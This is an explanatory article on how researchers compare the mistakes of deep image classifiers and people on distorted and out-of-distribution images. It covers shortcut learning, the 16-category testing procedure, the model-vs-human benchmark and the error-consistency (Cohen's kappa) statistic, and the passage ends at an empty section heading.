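# Comparing the errors of deep networks and people on out-of-distribution images

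## Why compare the mistakes of people and networks on unusual images?

Researchers compare the errors of deep neural networks and people to find out whether they recognise objects in similar ways. The networks learn to name objects from large collections of labelled pictures. Researchers show networks and people the same images, note which ones each gets wrong, and measure how much the two sets of mistakes overlap. Most of the images are unusual because they are blurred, noisy, reduced to an outline, or covered in the wrong texture.

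A person and a network can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose each classifies the same 100 photographs and gets 95 right, but the five that the person misses are different from the five that the network misses. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, point out that two such observers still agree (both right or both wrong) on 90% of the images, because both are right most of the time.

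Something like this happens with real networks. *Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) reports that standard networks failed on some distorted images that every human observer named correctly, and correctly named some that every observer got wrong. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people on the altered images in the 2021 tests, but it did poorly when tested on whether it missed the same images as people. Those networks are now old, but the mismatch persists. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that people's errors still resemble other people's errors more than any tested model's errors do.

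### The networks and their training photographs

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A deep neural network does this with a very large number of simple units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training means showing the network labelled examples and adjusting the connections until its labels are right. Whatever it uses to tell cats from dogs comes from these examples, since nobody gives it a description of either animal.

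Most research on this question relies on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A yearly contest gave programs 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 classes for training, then tested them on 50,000 new images. An answer counted as an error only if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that a deep network named AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner, which was not a deep network. The best networks later brought the error rate below 1%, and the contest has not run since 2017.

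AlexNet was a convolutional network, or CNN. A CNN applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers combine the responses of earlier layers into larger patterns. The ResNets, which led the field from 2015 to 2020, are also CNNs.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine, including distant ones. This makes it easier for the network to use global properties of the image. ViTs began to replace CNNs as the standard design around 2020.

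A vision-language model learns from images together with text. The best-known early example is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the words that accompanied them on the web. The term "vision-language" describes a model's training data more than its architecture. The CLIP model in the 2021 tests, for example, processed images with a vision transformer.

### Why ordinary photographs no longer separate people from networks

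*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports that people and CNNs both score about 96% on plain ImageNet photographs when choosing from 16 broad categories such as car, dog and chair. Such high accuracy leaves few errors to compare. In 1,000 photographs, each observer would make about 40 mistakes. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, the two would both be right or both be wrong on about 923 photographs, including one or two that both got wrong by chance. Only a few dozen images could therefore show whether people and CNNs recognise objects in different ways.

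Xu and colleagues make the same complaint about clear images, where a network may look well aligned with people merely because both rarely fail. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann named their statistic "error consistency" because an image that both observers get right is weak evidence about how either one reached the answer, though the statistic counts shared successes as well as shared failures.

A high score on ordinary photographs is also hard to interpret. Test photographs are normally split off at random from the same pool as the training photographs, so the two sets have the same statistics, and the test set is called in-distribution. Any regularity that helps in training will therefore help in the test, even if it has little to do with the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on such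 tests but fails when conditions change.

Their toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task perfectly:

- go by the shape;
- count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller;
- go by the location.

A person would classify the objects by shape, but the simple network that the researchers trained used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects to new corners. The network had not failed to learn what the training pictures contained, because nothing in them marked shape as the intended answer. As long as the test pictures keep the objects in the same corners, no test score can show whether the network uses shape or location.

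Networks can take the same kinds of shortcuts with photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, and networks that labelled cows well on pasture failed when the cow was on a beach. A network could also label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals new to it. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

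Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues doubted in 2020 that a large enough training set could cure this, because large collections carry systematic biases too. For ImageNet in particular, there is a more direct reason for suspicion. Wichmann and Geirhos describe BagNet, a modified ResNet that uses only small local patches and cannot represent an object's overall shape. It still learned ImageNet successfully, and it resembled several standard networks in its errors and in the features it was sensitive to. So a network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape, which people would consider the obvious property to use.

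### Out-of-distribution images

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image differs statistically from the images a network learned from but still has a correct label. For a network trained only on clean photographs, OOD images include a photograph of a dog under heavy visual noise, the dog's black silhouette, and a line drawing of the dog.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give three criteria for a good OOD test. The images must really differ from the training images. Each image must have a right answer, which rules out pure white noise. And the test should be hard for most current networks, because a test that every network passes can't distinguish between them.

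People and networks make more mistakes on unusual images than on ordinary photographs, which gives researchers more errors to compare. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested ten people and sixteen CNNs on 160 silhouettes. The people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 45%, or about 40 mistakes per person and 88 per network. At 96% accuracy, they would each have made about six mistakes on 160 ordinary photographs. (The paper's text gives the networks' average as 54%, but the scores in its table average 45%.) On 160 line drawings, the people scored between 61% and 96% and the networks between 14% and 38%.

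Images can also be too hard to be useful for this comparison. With 16 categories, guessing is right 6.25% of the time, and errors made by guessing carry no information. Xu and colleagues examined 65 combinations of distortion and strength from the 2021 human data. People did about as well as on undistorted images in 7 of them, and their accuracy was not reliably above guessing in 11, which leaves 47 that are useful for comparison. In the group of most severe distortions, agreement between people also largely collapsed, so there was little shared human pattern for a network to match.

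Unusual images also distinguish rules that give the same answers on ordinary images, and this may matter more for studying strategies than the extra errors do. An image with a moon in a new corner is OOD, and the location rule and the shape rule give different answers on it. This approach has a precedent in neuroscience, where physiologists worked out what certain cells in the visual system respond to by showing animals bare bars of light, which hardly occur in nature.

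The term "out of distribution" fits people awkwardly because it refers to a training set. People have no training set, only a lifetime of seeing varied things, including fog, shadows and cartoons. Xu and colleagues therefore prefer to grade images by how far human accuracy drops on them. The term has also become looser for networks. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues thought CLIP's 400 million web images were unlikely to include many of their exact distortions, but likely to include greyscale and low-contrast pictures. For such a network, some "out-of-distribution" images are probably just less common in the training set.

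Accuracy on OOD images now distinguishes people from networks less well than it used to, as happened earlier with accuracy on ordinary photographs. By 2021 the best networks matched or beat people on most of the 17 OOD image sets tested, though people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. The networks' errors still differed from people's. On *LAION-C* (2025), an OOD benchmark for networks trained on web-scale data, error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

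### Strategies and answers

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann distinguish a decision rule from a strategy. A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs, such as which images get the label "cat" and which get "chair". A strategy is the procedure that produces the mapping, and different strategies can produce the same decision rule.

They illustrate this with sorting. Given the list 7, 2, 9, 4, Quicksort picks one number, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this within each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the two sorted halves. Both return 2, 4, 7, 9, and their outputs match for every other list too, although the steps in between have little in common. A program that shuffles the list will usually return something else, and that output is enough to tell that it isn't doing what the other two do.

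If two observers err on quite different images, they are very likely using different strategies. Observers who err on the same images may share a strategy, but how much more one can conclude is disputed. Differences in errors need careful interpretation when the observers are people, who get tired and press wrong keys, so that even two people with the same strategy would not make identical errors. This is one reason to judge networks against the agreement between two people rather than against perfect agreement.

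Quicksort and Mergesort share a decision rule, so no list can separate them by their output. In the stars and moons example, going by shape and going by location are different decision rules that happen to agree on the training pictures, and a well-chosen image exposes the difference. OOD images can only help with differences that change the answer to some image. Using them to compare human and machine vision therefore rests on the empirical assumption that the interesting differences are of this kind. The errors on silhouettes and line drawings suggest that many of them are.

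Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a tacit "same strategy assumption", in which people who see human-like performance suppose that a human-like method produced it. They tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the different paints. (The researchers heard this story by word of mouth, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.) Comparative psychologists have long guarded against this mistake with Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain it. Under the proposed version for machine learning, they should not credit a network with a higher ability if a shortcut is enough to explain its behaviour.

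The idea of looking at single responses is much older than deep networks. In 1964, David Green published a paper on how consistently listeners judge whether they have heard a sound. The paper belongs to psychophysics, the field that measures how people's responses depend on physical stimuli. Green argued for a "molecular" psychophysics, in which a model should predict a person's response to each stimulus, whereas models in the usual "molar" approach only had to predict the percentage correct. According to Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, he also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare models once the models became good enough. Roughly this happened with ImageNet half a century later.

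Many comparisons of people and networks before 2020 looked only at aggregate errors, typically by tabulating how often each observer mistook cats for dogs, dogs for bears and so on. Two observers can produce the same table even if they misclassify different images. Some studies did compare errors on individual images, but they first averaged all participants' answers, and one used a score that rose automatically with accuracy. Error consistency compares observers trial by trial and subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce.

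Comparing errors is an unusual form of interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network arrives at its outputs. Most interpretability work looks inside the network. For a CNN, researchers have every connection strength and every pixel of the training data, yet they have still found the behaviour hard to explain. Some popular methods for visualising what a network responds to later turned out to be misleading, and in 2023 Wichmann and Geirhos judged that neither these visualisations nor heatmaps of the important image regions sufficiently explained what a network had learned.

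Error comparison relies only on behaviour, as psychologists must when they study people. It can therefore be applied to a person, a CNN and a vision transformer, even though they have no matching internal parts to compare. A low score means that two observers probably work differently, but it doesn't show how either one works. To test whether an observer relies on a particular feature, researchers need images designed around that feature, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always call this a cat. If a network answers "elephant", the error suggests that it relied on texture.

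## How are people and networks tested on the same images?

In the usual procedure, a person in a dark room sees an image very briefly and picks one of 16 categories, and a network has to pick from the same 16 for the same image. The procedure comes from Felix Wichmann's vision laboratory at the University of Tübingen. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used it to collect the human answers for the model-vs-human benchmark in 2021.

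### One trial for a person

The timetable of a trial goes back to Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*:

1. A small square appears at the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, to draw the observer's gaze there.
2. The image replaces the square for 200 milliseconds.
3. A patch of visual noise, the mask, covers the same place for 200 milliseconds.
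4. Icons for the 16 categories appear for 1,500 milliseconds, and the observer clicks on one.

The next trial starts after these 2.2 seconds whether or not the observer has clicked, so observers who are unsure have to guess. A missing answer counts as an error, so a few of the human errors have nothing to do with vision. Observers gave no answer in about 1.9% of the 2018 trials, whereas networks always answer.

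In the 2021 experiments, the image was 3 degrees of visual angle wide, or about 5.6 cm on a screen 107 cm away. An image this small falls on or near the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, so the observer doesn't need to look around. The 200-millisecond presentation allows roughly one glance. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues were interested in "core object recognition", the fast recognition people manage within a single glance.

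The mask is there because most of the tested networks are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through the layers once, from first to last. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, which can then process the image again. This recurrent processing takes extra time, but it can continue after the image disappears because the brain activity that the image caused doesn't stop at once. The mask disrupts that activity by showing a new pattern in the same place, so people should have to rely mostly on the first sweep of signals, the part of human vision most like a feedforward network. The mask is "1/f" noise, in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones in roughly the same proportion as in photographs.

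How well this works is uncertain. A mask limits recurrent processing without ruling it out, and researchers can't tell from a participant's click on an icon how much of it remained. Halfway through their experiments, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues multiplied the mask's pixel values by four to make it more effective. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may also lower human scores.

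Before the 2021 experiments, observers took an eye test, named all 16 icons aloud and practised on 320 undistorted images. During practice, they heard a beep after each wrong answer, and the screen highlighted the right one. During the experiment, they got no feedback on individual images, so they couldn't use corrections to learn how to read a distortion. They saw their average score after every 80 trials, and good scores earned a bonus of up to €15 on top of €10 an hour.

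### One trial for a network

A network takes in the pixels once, without a fixation square or mask, and returns 1,000 probabilities, one for each ImageNet class. People couldn't choose from these classes because they include over a hundred breeds of dog, and few people know them all. The experiments therefore use 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, elephant and bear), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard).

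The researchers match the network's 1,000 classes to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. A German shepherd is a kind of dog, for example, so its probability counts toward "dog". In total, 227 classes belong to one of the categories, and the researchers ignore the rest. They average the probabilities of the classes in each category, and the category with the highest average is the network's answer.

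Averaging the class probabilities instead of adding them can change the network's answer. Suppose a network gives 100 dog classes a probability of 0.4% each and five cat classes 6% each. The dog classes add up to 40% and the cat classes to 30%, so adding would make the answer "dog". The averages are 0.4% for dog and 6% for cat, so averaging makes it "cat".

Averaging corrects for what the network learned about how common things are. Say that category *k* contains *n* of the 1,000 classes, and that their probabilities for some image add up to *S*. If all classes were about equally common in training, the network learned to expect category *k* with probability *n*/1000. In the experiment every category is equally likely, with probability 1/16. Bayes' rule says to divide *S* by the old expectation and multiply by the new one:

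*S* × (1/16) ÷ (*n*/1000) = 62.5 × *S*/*n*

The factor 62.5 is the same for all categories, so only *S*/*n* matters, and that is the average. (The 2018 study added the probabilities up, which favours categories with many classes, such as dog.)

This argument depends on the network's probabilities being trustworthy, and on heavily distorted images they often aren't. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues found that their networks' confidence rose again at some of the strongest levels of noise. The main alternative is to train a new final layer with 16 outputs for each network. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues decided against this because the training choices could change the results. In ShuffleNet, a small CNN, the final layer holds more than half of the adjustable connections.

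A vision-language model such as CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It converts images and texts into strings of numbers, and is trained to make these strings similar when an image and a text belong together. To classify an image, researchers write a sentence for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose sentence best matches the image. *Prompts for Image Classification*, a file from OpenAI's work on CLIP, lists class names and sentence templates to put them in. The guide to *zero shot classification* for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the model, describes how to do this with all 1,000 ImageNet names, which gives a probability for each class. Researchers can average these probabilities into the 16 categories, as for any other network, or write sentences for only the 16 categories. They can also give a model that generates text the image and the 16 names,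 and instruct it to pick one.

The wording of the sentences affects a vision-language model's accuracy, so two teams that word them differently could get different mistakes from the same model on the same images. This complication doesn't arise with a standard CNN.

### The 17 image sets

Twelve of the sets come from the 2018 study and were made by applying a fixed computation to photographs. Nine of these use several strengths of the alteration, and the other three have only an altered version and the original. The remaining five sets have no levels. The levels in the table include the unaltered image.

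| Image set | Change to the image | Levels | People | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Removes the colour | 2 | 4 | 1,280 |
| False colour | Swaps colours for their opposites at the same brightness | 2 | 4 | 1,120 |
| Contrast | Pulls all pixels towards grey | 8 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random amount to each pixel | 8 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Low-pass | Blurs the image | 8 | 4 | 1,280 |
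| High-pass | Keeps only fine detail | 8 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Phase noise | Shifts the image's component waves at random | 7 | 4 | 1,120 |
| Power equalisation | Gives the component waves average strengths | 2 | 4 | 1,120 |
| Rotation | Turns the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 4 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Eidolon I, II and III | Scrambles the image in three ways | 8 each | 4 each | 1,280 each |
| Sketches | Shows a drawing of the object | – | 7 | 800 |
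| Stylised images | Replaces the texture with the style of a painting | – | 5 | 800 |
| Edges | Keeps only the lines that an edge detector finds | – | 10 | 160 |
| Silhouettes | Fills the object's outline with black | – | 10 | 160 |
| Cue conflict | Gives the object the texture of a different object | – | 10 | 1,280 |

Most of the computations are simple. To lower the contrast to a fraction *c*, for instance, the program replaces each pixel value *v* (from 0 for black to 1 for white) with *cv* + (1 − *c*)/2. At 10% contrast, black becomes 0.45 and white becomes 0.55, so the whole picture has only a narrow range of greys.

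Phase noise and power equalisation both treat an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, from very broad to very fine. Phase noise moves each pattern sideways by a random amount, so the patterns no longer line up to form clear edges. Power equalisation leaves the patterns in place and gives each one its average strength across all the images. An eidolon is a systematically scrambled version of a picture. The three eidolon sets differ in coherence. At full coherence (Eidolon I), small regions stay intact while the overall arrangement breaks up, and at zero coherence (Eidolon III), the small regions break up too.

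The numbers in the table add up to the benchmark's 90 observers and 85,120 trials. The 90 is a sum over the sets, so anyone who took part in two experiments would count twice. The answers for edges, silhouettes and cue-conflict images are older than the rest and come from a study of shape and texture. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had already used them when they introduced error consistency.

When a person's 1,280 trials cover eight levels, each level gets only 160 images (ten per category), as many as the whole silhouette set contains. The benchmark's scores exclude the easiest level, because it isn't out-of-distribution, and any level at which people average less than 20% correct. For image contrast, this removes the 100%, 3% and 1% levels and keeps the five between 100% and 3%.

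The benchmark's software, *modelvshuman*, downloads the images, runs a model on them and compares its answers with the stored human ones, so researchers can test a new network without testing more people.

### The 2018 study

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues tested students and three well-known CNNs (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on the twelve distortions, collecting 82,880 human trials. People were more accurate on nearly all the distortions, and the networks' accuracy fell quickly as the distortions got stronger. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the undistorted originals, which should have helped them if it made any difference.

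On many strongly distorted images, the networks also named only a few of the 16 categories, whatever the images showed. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 4 bits if an observer uses all 16 answers equally often and 0 bits if the observer always gives the same answer. The entropy of people's answers stayed fairly close to 4 bits.

One possible explanation is that a network always gives its most probable answer, so a slight preference for one category can decide every trial. The researchers tested this on another CNN, ResNet-50, by drawing its answers at random according to its probabilities. Making its answers as varied as people's reduced its accuracy to below 10% at one medium level of uniform noise, where people were right 75% of the time.

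They then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the distorted images. A network trained on one distortion beat people by a large margin on that distortion. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person, but a network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other.

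Training on more distortions didn't solve this. Two networks trained on eight kinds of images at once, with one kind of noise left out, and did well on all eight. On the omitted noise they were right only 11% to 14% of the time, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise and about 6% for guessing. Some networks trained on uniform noise and another distortion improved on a few distortions that were new to them. But they had also trained for twice as long, and longer training alone helped the network trained only on uniform noise, so the mixture may not have caused the improvement.

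Geirhos, Temme and colleagues concluded that training a network on distorted images might not be enough to prepare it for unfamiliar distortions. The best networks were as accurate as people by 2021, so the accuracy results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Why everyone must see the same images

The 2018 study couldn't show whether people and networks fail on the same images, because each person saw a different selection. For each observer, the researchers drew 70 to 80 photographs per category from a pool of 213,555. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, since an unlucky selection affects only one person, but it leaves almost no shared images for comparing two people. If the categories were equally large, two people who each saw 1,280 photographs would have about eight in common, usually at different levels of distortion.

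Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues therefore considered the 2018 human data unusable for image-level comparison. Researchers could still have a network classify the images each person saw and measure how far its mistakes overlap with that person's. But they would have no measure of agreement between people for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a low score was a failure of the network or as high as two people would score with each other.

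Image size also differed in half of the 2018 experiments. People saw images 256 pixels wide, while the networks received only the central 224 pixels, so an object near the border could be visible to people but cropped out of the network's input. For the benchmark, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues cropped all the images to 224 pixels and collected new answers for the twelve sets, showing every observer of a set the same images.

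The file format can affect accuracy. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues repeated their contrast experiment with three people, using PNG files instead of JPEG files, which lose some information. The people's accuracy rose by 2.68 percentage points on average, and the networks did better too.

Everyone sees the same images, but Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann recommend shuffling the order for each person. Otherwise, everyone would see the same images last, when they were tired, and would tend to fail on those images together. Researchers can sort the answers by image afterwards.

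### A few people in a laboratory or many online

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested only four people per image set. They could have recruited far more through a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they chose the laboratory because it let them control the timing to the millisecond, the screen brightness, the viewing distance and the observers' eyesight. They could also make sure that nobody was doing something else at the same time or being distracted by children in the room.

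They also had a statistical argument, for which they cite *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018). Smith and Little argue that larger samples, which psychologists often turn to after failed replications, don't cure poor measurement or poor experimental control. They prefer to test a few people many times and treat each person as a separate replication, so an effect that appears in all four people has in a sense been found four times. Their simulations support this but are about response times, so they are better evidence for the general approach than for having four people in an image experiment.

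Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, ran the same visual task in the Tübingen laboratory and on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw three distorted versions of a landscape and decided which of two was more similar to the third. An algorithm then learned from some of the answers to predict the others, which is harder when people answer carelessly. Its accuracy was surprisingly only slightly lower on the online data than on the laboratory data.

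This is encouraging for online testing, but the task was easy to move online. In the laboratory version people had up to 4.5 seconds to answer, and the researchers had chosen comparisons because these should depend less on screens and viewing conditions. They expected that simply copying traditional perception experiments onto Mechanical Turk would fail. *Sketch-and-test* (2020), which describes a tool for online experiments, gives a more optimistic account of psychology in general. It reports that most types of experiment give similar results online and in the laboratory, although participants sometimes pay too little attention, and that vision researchers have particular reason to worry about colour, size and timing.

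Laboratory testing is probably most important for the contrast set, because a badly adjusted monitor could make an image invisible. It matters less for silhouettes and sketches, which would look much the same on any decent screen. For these images, the main risks of testing online would be poor timing and distraction.

The drawback of testing people in a laboratory is that the results may not generalise to the wider population. The 2018 observers were all students aged 19 to 28. The benchmark's new observers came to the same laboratory for €10 an hour or course credit, so they were probably similar. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* quotes Smith and Little, who call estimates for a whole population "arguably of secondary concern", which is reasonable for a study of how one person's vision works.

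Testing only four people is less reasonable for this benchmark, which uses the average agreement between people as the standard for every network. Four people form only six pairs, and each person is in three of them, so one unusual observer can shift the average for a set considerably. More trials from the same four people would measure their agreement more precisely, but wouldn't show how much a different four would agree.

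## How is agreement between two sets of mistakes calculated?

Researchers have a person and a network classify the same images, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the two lists of marks. The usual measure, error consistency, is Cohen's kappa applied to these marks. Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960, and social scientists use it to check whether two people judging the same cases agree more often than expected by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted it to compare people with networks.

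### A worked example

Suppose a person and a network classify the same 100 images. The person gets 80 right, the network gets 60 right, and both fail on 16. The person therefore makes 20 mistakes, 4 of them on images that the network gets right. The network makes 40, including 24 on images that the person gets right. That leaves 56 images that both get right.

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
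|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The observed agreement is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong:

(56 + 16) / 100 = 0.72

Some of this agreement would occur even if the two sets of mistakes had nothing to do with each other. In that case the network would fail on the person's 20 difficult images as often as on any others, which is 40% of the time, or 8 images. It would succeed on 60% of the person's other 80 images, or 48. The two would therefore agree on 56 images. For two observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected agreement is

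*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

"Chance" in this formula means the overlap expected between unrelated mistakes. It depends only on the two accuracies, not on the number of categories, so it is different from the 1-in-16 chance of guessing an image correctly.

Kappa compares the observed and expected agreement:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.72 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.16 / 0.44 = 0.36

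The person and the network agreed on 16 more images than expected, out of a possible 44. Dividing 16 by 44 puts pairs of observers with different accuracies on a common scale. Without the division, a very accurate pair could never score much above zero, because chance alone would account for nearly all of their agreement.

With the two accuracies fixed, kappa depends only on the number of shared mistakes. Every extra shared mistake also creates an extra shared success, because each observer's total number of mistakes stays the same. If *e* is the number of images that both get wrong, the formula for this example simplifies to

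kappa = (*e* − 8) / 22

Eight shared mistakes give a kappa of 0, and each additional one adds about 0.05. With no shared mistakes, kappa would be −0.36, which means each observer tends to succeed where the other fails. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann interpret a kappa of 0 as a sign of independent strategies, a positive value as a sign of similar ones, and a negative value as a sign of inverse ones. Accuracy and the choice of images also affect the score, so this interpretation needs some care.

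### Why raw agreement misleads

The two observers who each got 95 of 100 photographs right but missed different ones have a raw agreement of 0.90. This makes them look more alike than the person and the network in the worked example, whose raw agreement is 0.72. But the two observers' expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so their kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

If they instead made the same five mistakes, their raw agreement would rise only from 0.90 to 1, while kappa would rise from −0.05 to 1. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that networks trained on very large collections of images approached the human level of raw agreement but not of kappa. Much of the apparent progress in raw agreement came from higher accuracy.

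The correction makes the score sensitive to single images when there are few mistakes. For the two observers with five mistakes each, one more shared mistake raises kappa by 0.21, more than four times as much as in the worked example. A single wrong key press could therefore noticeably change the result, and confidence intervals are wide for such accurate observers.

### How unequal accuracy caps the score

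The network in the worked example made twice as many mistakes as the person, so even if it had failed on all 20 images that the person got wrong, it would also have failed on 20 that the person got right. The observed agreement would then have been 0.80, and kappa would have been 0.24 / 0.44 = 0.55, which is the highest value a network with 60% accuracy can reach with this person.

In general, the observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|, and it can't fall below |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1|. Putting the upper limit into the formula for kappa gives the highest possible score for each pair of accuracies. For a person who is 80% accurate, the limits are:

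| Network's accuracy | Highest observed agreement | Expected agreement | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The cap is low when a network is much better than people, just as it is when a network is much worse. It is lower at 95% accuracy than at 60%. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a network that makes no mistakes gets a kappa of exactly 0, whatever the other observer's accuracy. If both observers are perfect, however, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

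The cap that accuracy puts on kappa can explain much of a low score. On the cue-conflict images, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found an average kappa of 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. When the shape counts as the right answer, the ten people averaged about 78% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 18%. The highest kappa possible with those accuracies is about 0.12, so about four-fifths of the gap between 0.07 and 0.33 would remain however well the network's mistakes matched people's. The difference in accuracy reflects the network's tendency to name the texture, but the accuracies already show this, so the kappa of 0.07 adds less than it seems to.

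Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also give limits that depend only on the expected agreement. These are looser, because different pairs of accuracies can produce the same expected agreement. Two observers who are both about 67% accurate have the same expected agreement as the pair in the worked example, 0.56, but their equal accuracies allow a kappa of 1. An expected agreement of 0.56 therefore limits kappa only to between −0.49 and 1. Knowing the example's accuracies, 80% and 60%, narrows the range to between −0.36 and 0.55.

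Kappa corrects for accuracy but is not independent of it. When Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann simulated unrelated observers, kappa showed no correlation with the agreement expected from the observers' accuracies alone. When two observers' mistakes are related, however, their accuracies can affect kappa. Klein and colleagues conclude that kappa is straightforward to interpret only when the two accuracies are similar.

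One could instead rescale the score by its limits. The pair in the worked example reached 0.36 out of a possible 0.55, or about two-thirds of the maximum. Klein and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal by Veli Safak to rescale kappa between its theoretical limits, but they keep the standard version because most studies use it. Rescaling also has a drawback. A network with 20% accuracy would get a perfect score if it succeeded only on images that the person got right, even though it failed on most of them.

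### From one pair to a benchmark score

The model-vs-human benchmark combines many such comparisons into one number for each network. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues calculate kappa for each person at each level of distortion. They average the results over the people and levels in each image set, then over the 17 sets.

Suppose the 100 images in the worked example were one level of blur, and the network's kappas with four people at that level were 0.36, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26. The average for the level is 0.30. If the average at the only other level is 0.20, the network's score for blur is the average of the two, 0.25. If it scores 0.10 and 0.40 on two other image sets, its overall score is the average of all three sets, which is also 0.25. A person's score is calculated the same way, by comparing that person with everyone else who saw the same images.

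Calculating kappa separately at each distortion level keeps differences in difficulty from inflating it. Suppose two observers are both 90% accurate on 100 mildly blurred images and both 30% accurate on 100 heavily blurred ones. Within each level their mistakes are unrelated, so kappa is 0 both times. If all 200 images were pooled, both observers would be 60% accurate, and their expected agreement would be 0.52. But they would agree on 82% of the mildly blurred images and 58% of the heavily blurred ones, or 70% overall, which gives a kappa of 0.38. All of that apparent agreement comes from heavy blur being harder for both observers.

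Averaging across distortion levels hides differences between them. A network could match people well under mild distortion and badly under heavy distortion, yet have the same average as a network with the opposite pattern. Xu, Dickens and colleagues therefore report separate results for images that people find moderately difficult and images they find very difficult.

Every image set also has the same weight in the final score, whatever its size. The 160 silhouettes together count as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images, so each silhouette has eight times as much influence as each cue-conflict image. Equal weighting stops the largest sets from dominating, but it makes the score depend heavily on a few small ones.

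Some researchers then divide a network's score by the typical score between two people. Klein and colleagues report that Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, does this for each level of distortion. If two people typically had a kappa of 0.45 on the images in the worked example, the network's 0.36 would become 0.8, or 80% of the human level. The ratio becomes unstable where people barely agree. If the kappa between people were 0.05, a network would need only 0.04 to reach the same 80%. Xu, Dickens and colleagues use a similar ratio but first leave out the levels at which people were more or less guessing.

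The benchmark's overall ranking is based on each network's average rank across three measures: error consistency, observed agreement, and the average squared difference in accuracy, which would be (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 in the worked example. A large difference between a network's accuracy and people's can therefore lower its place in the ranking both directly and by limiting how high its kappa can be.

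### When both are wrong in different ways

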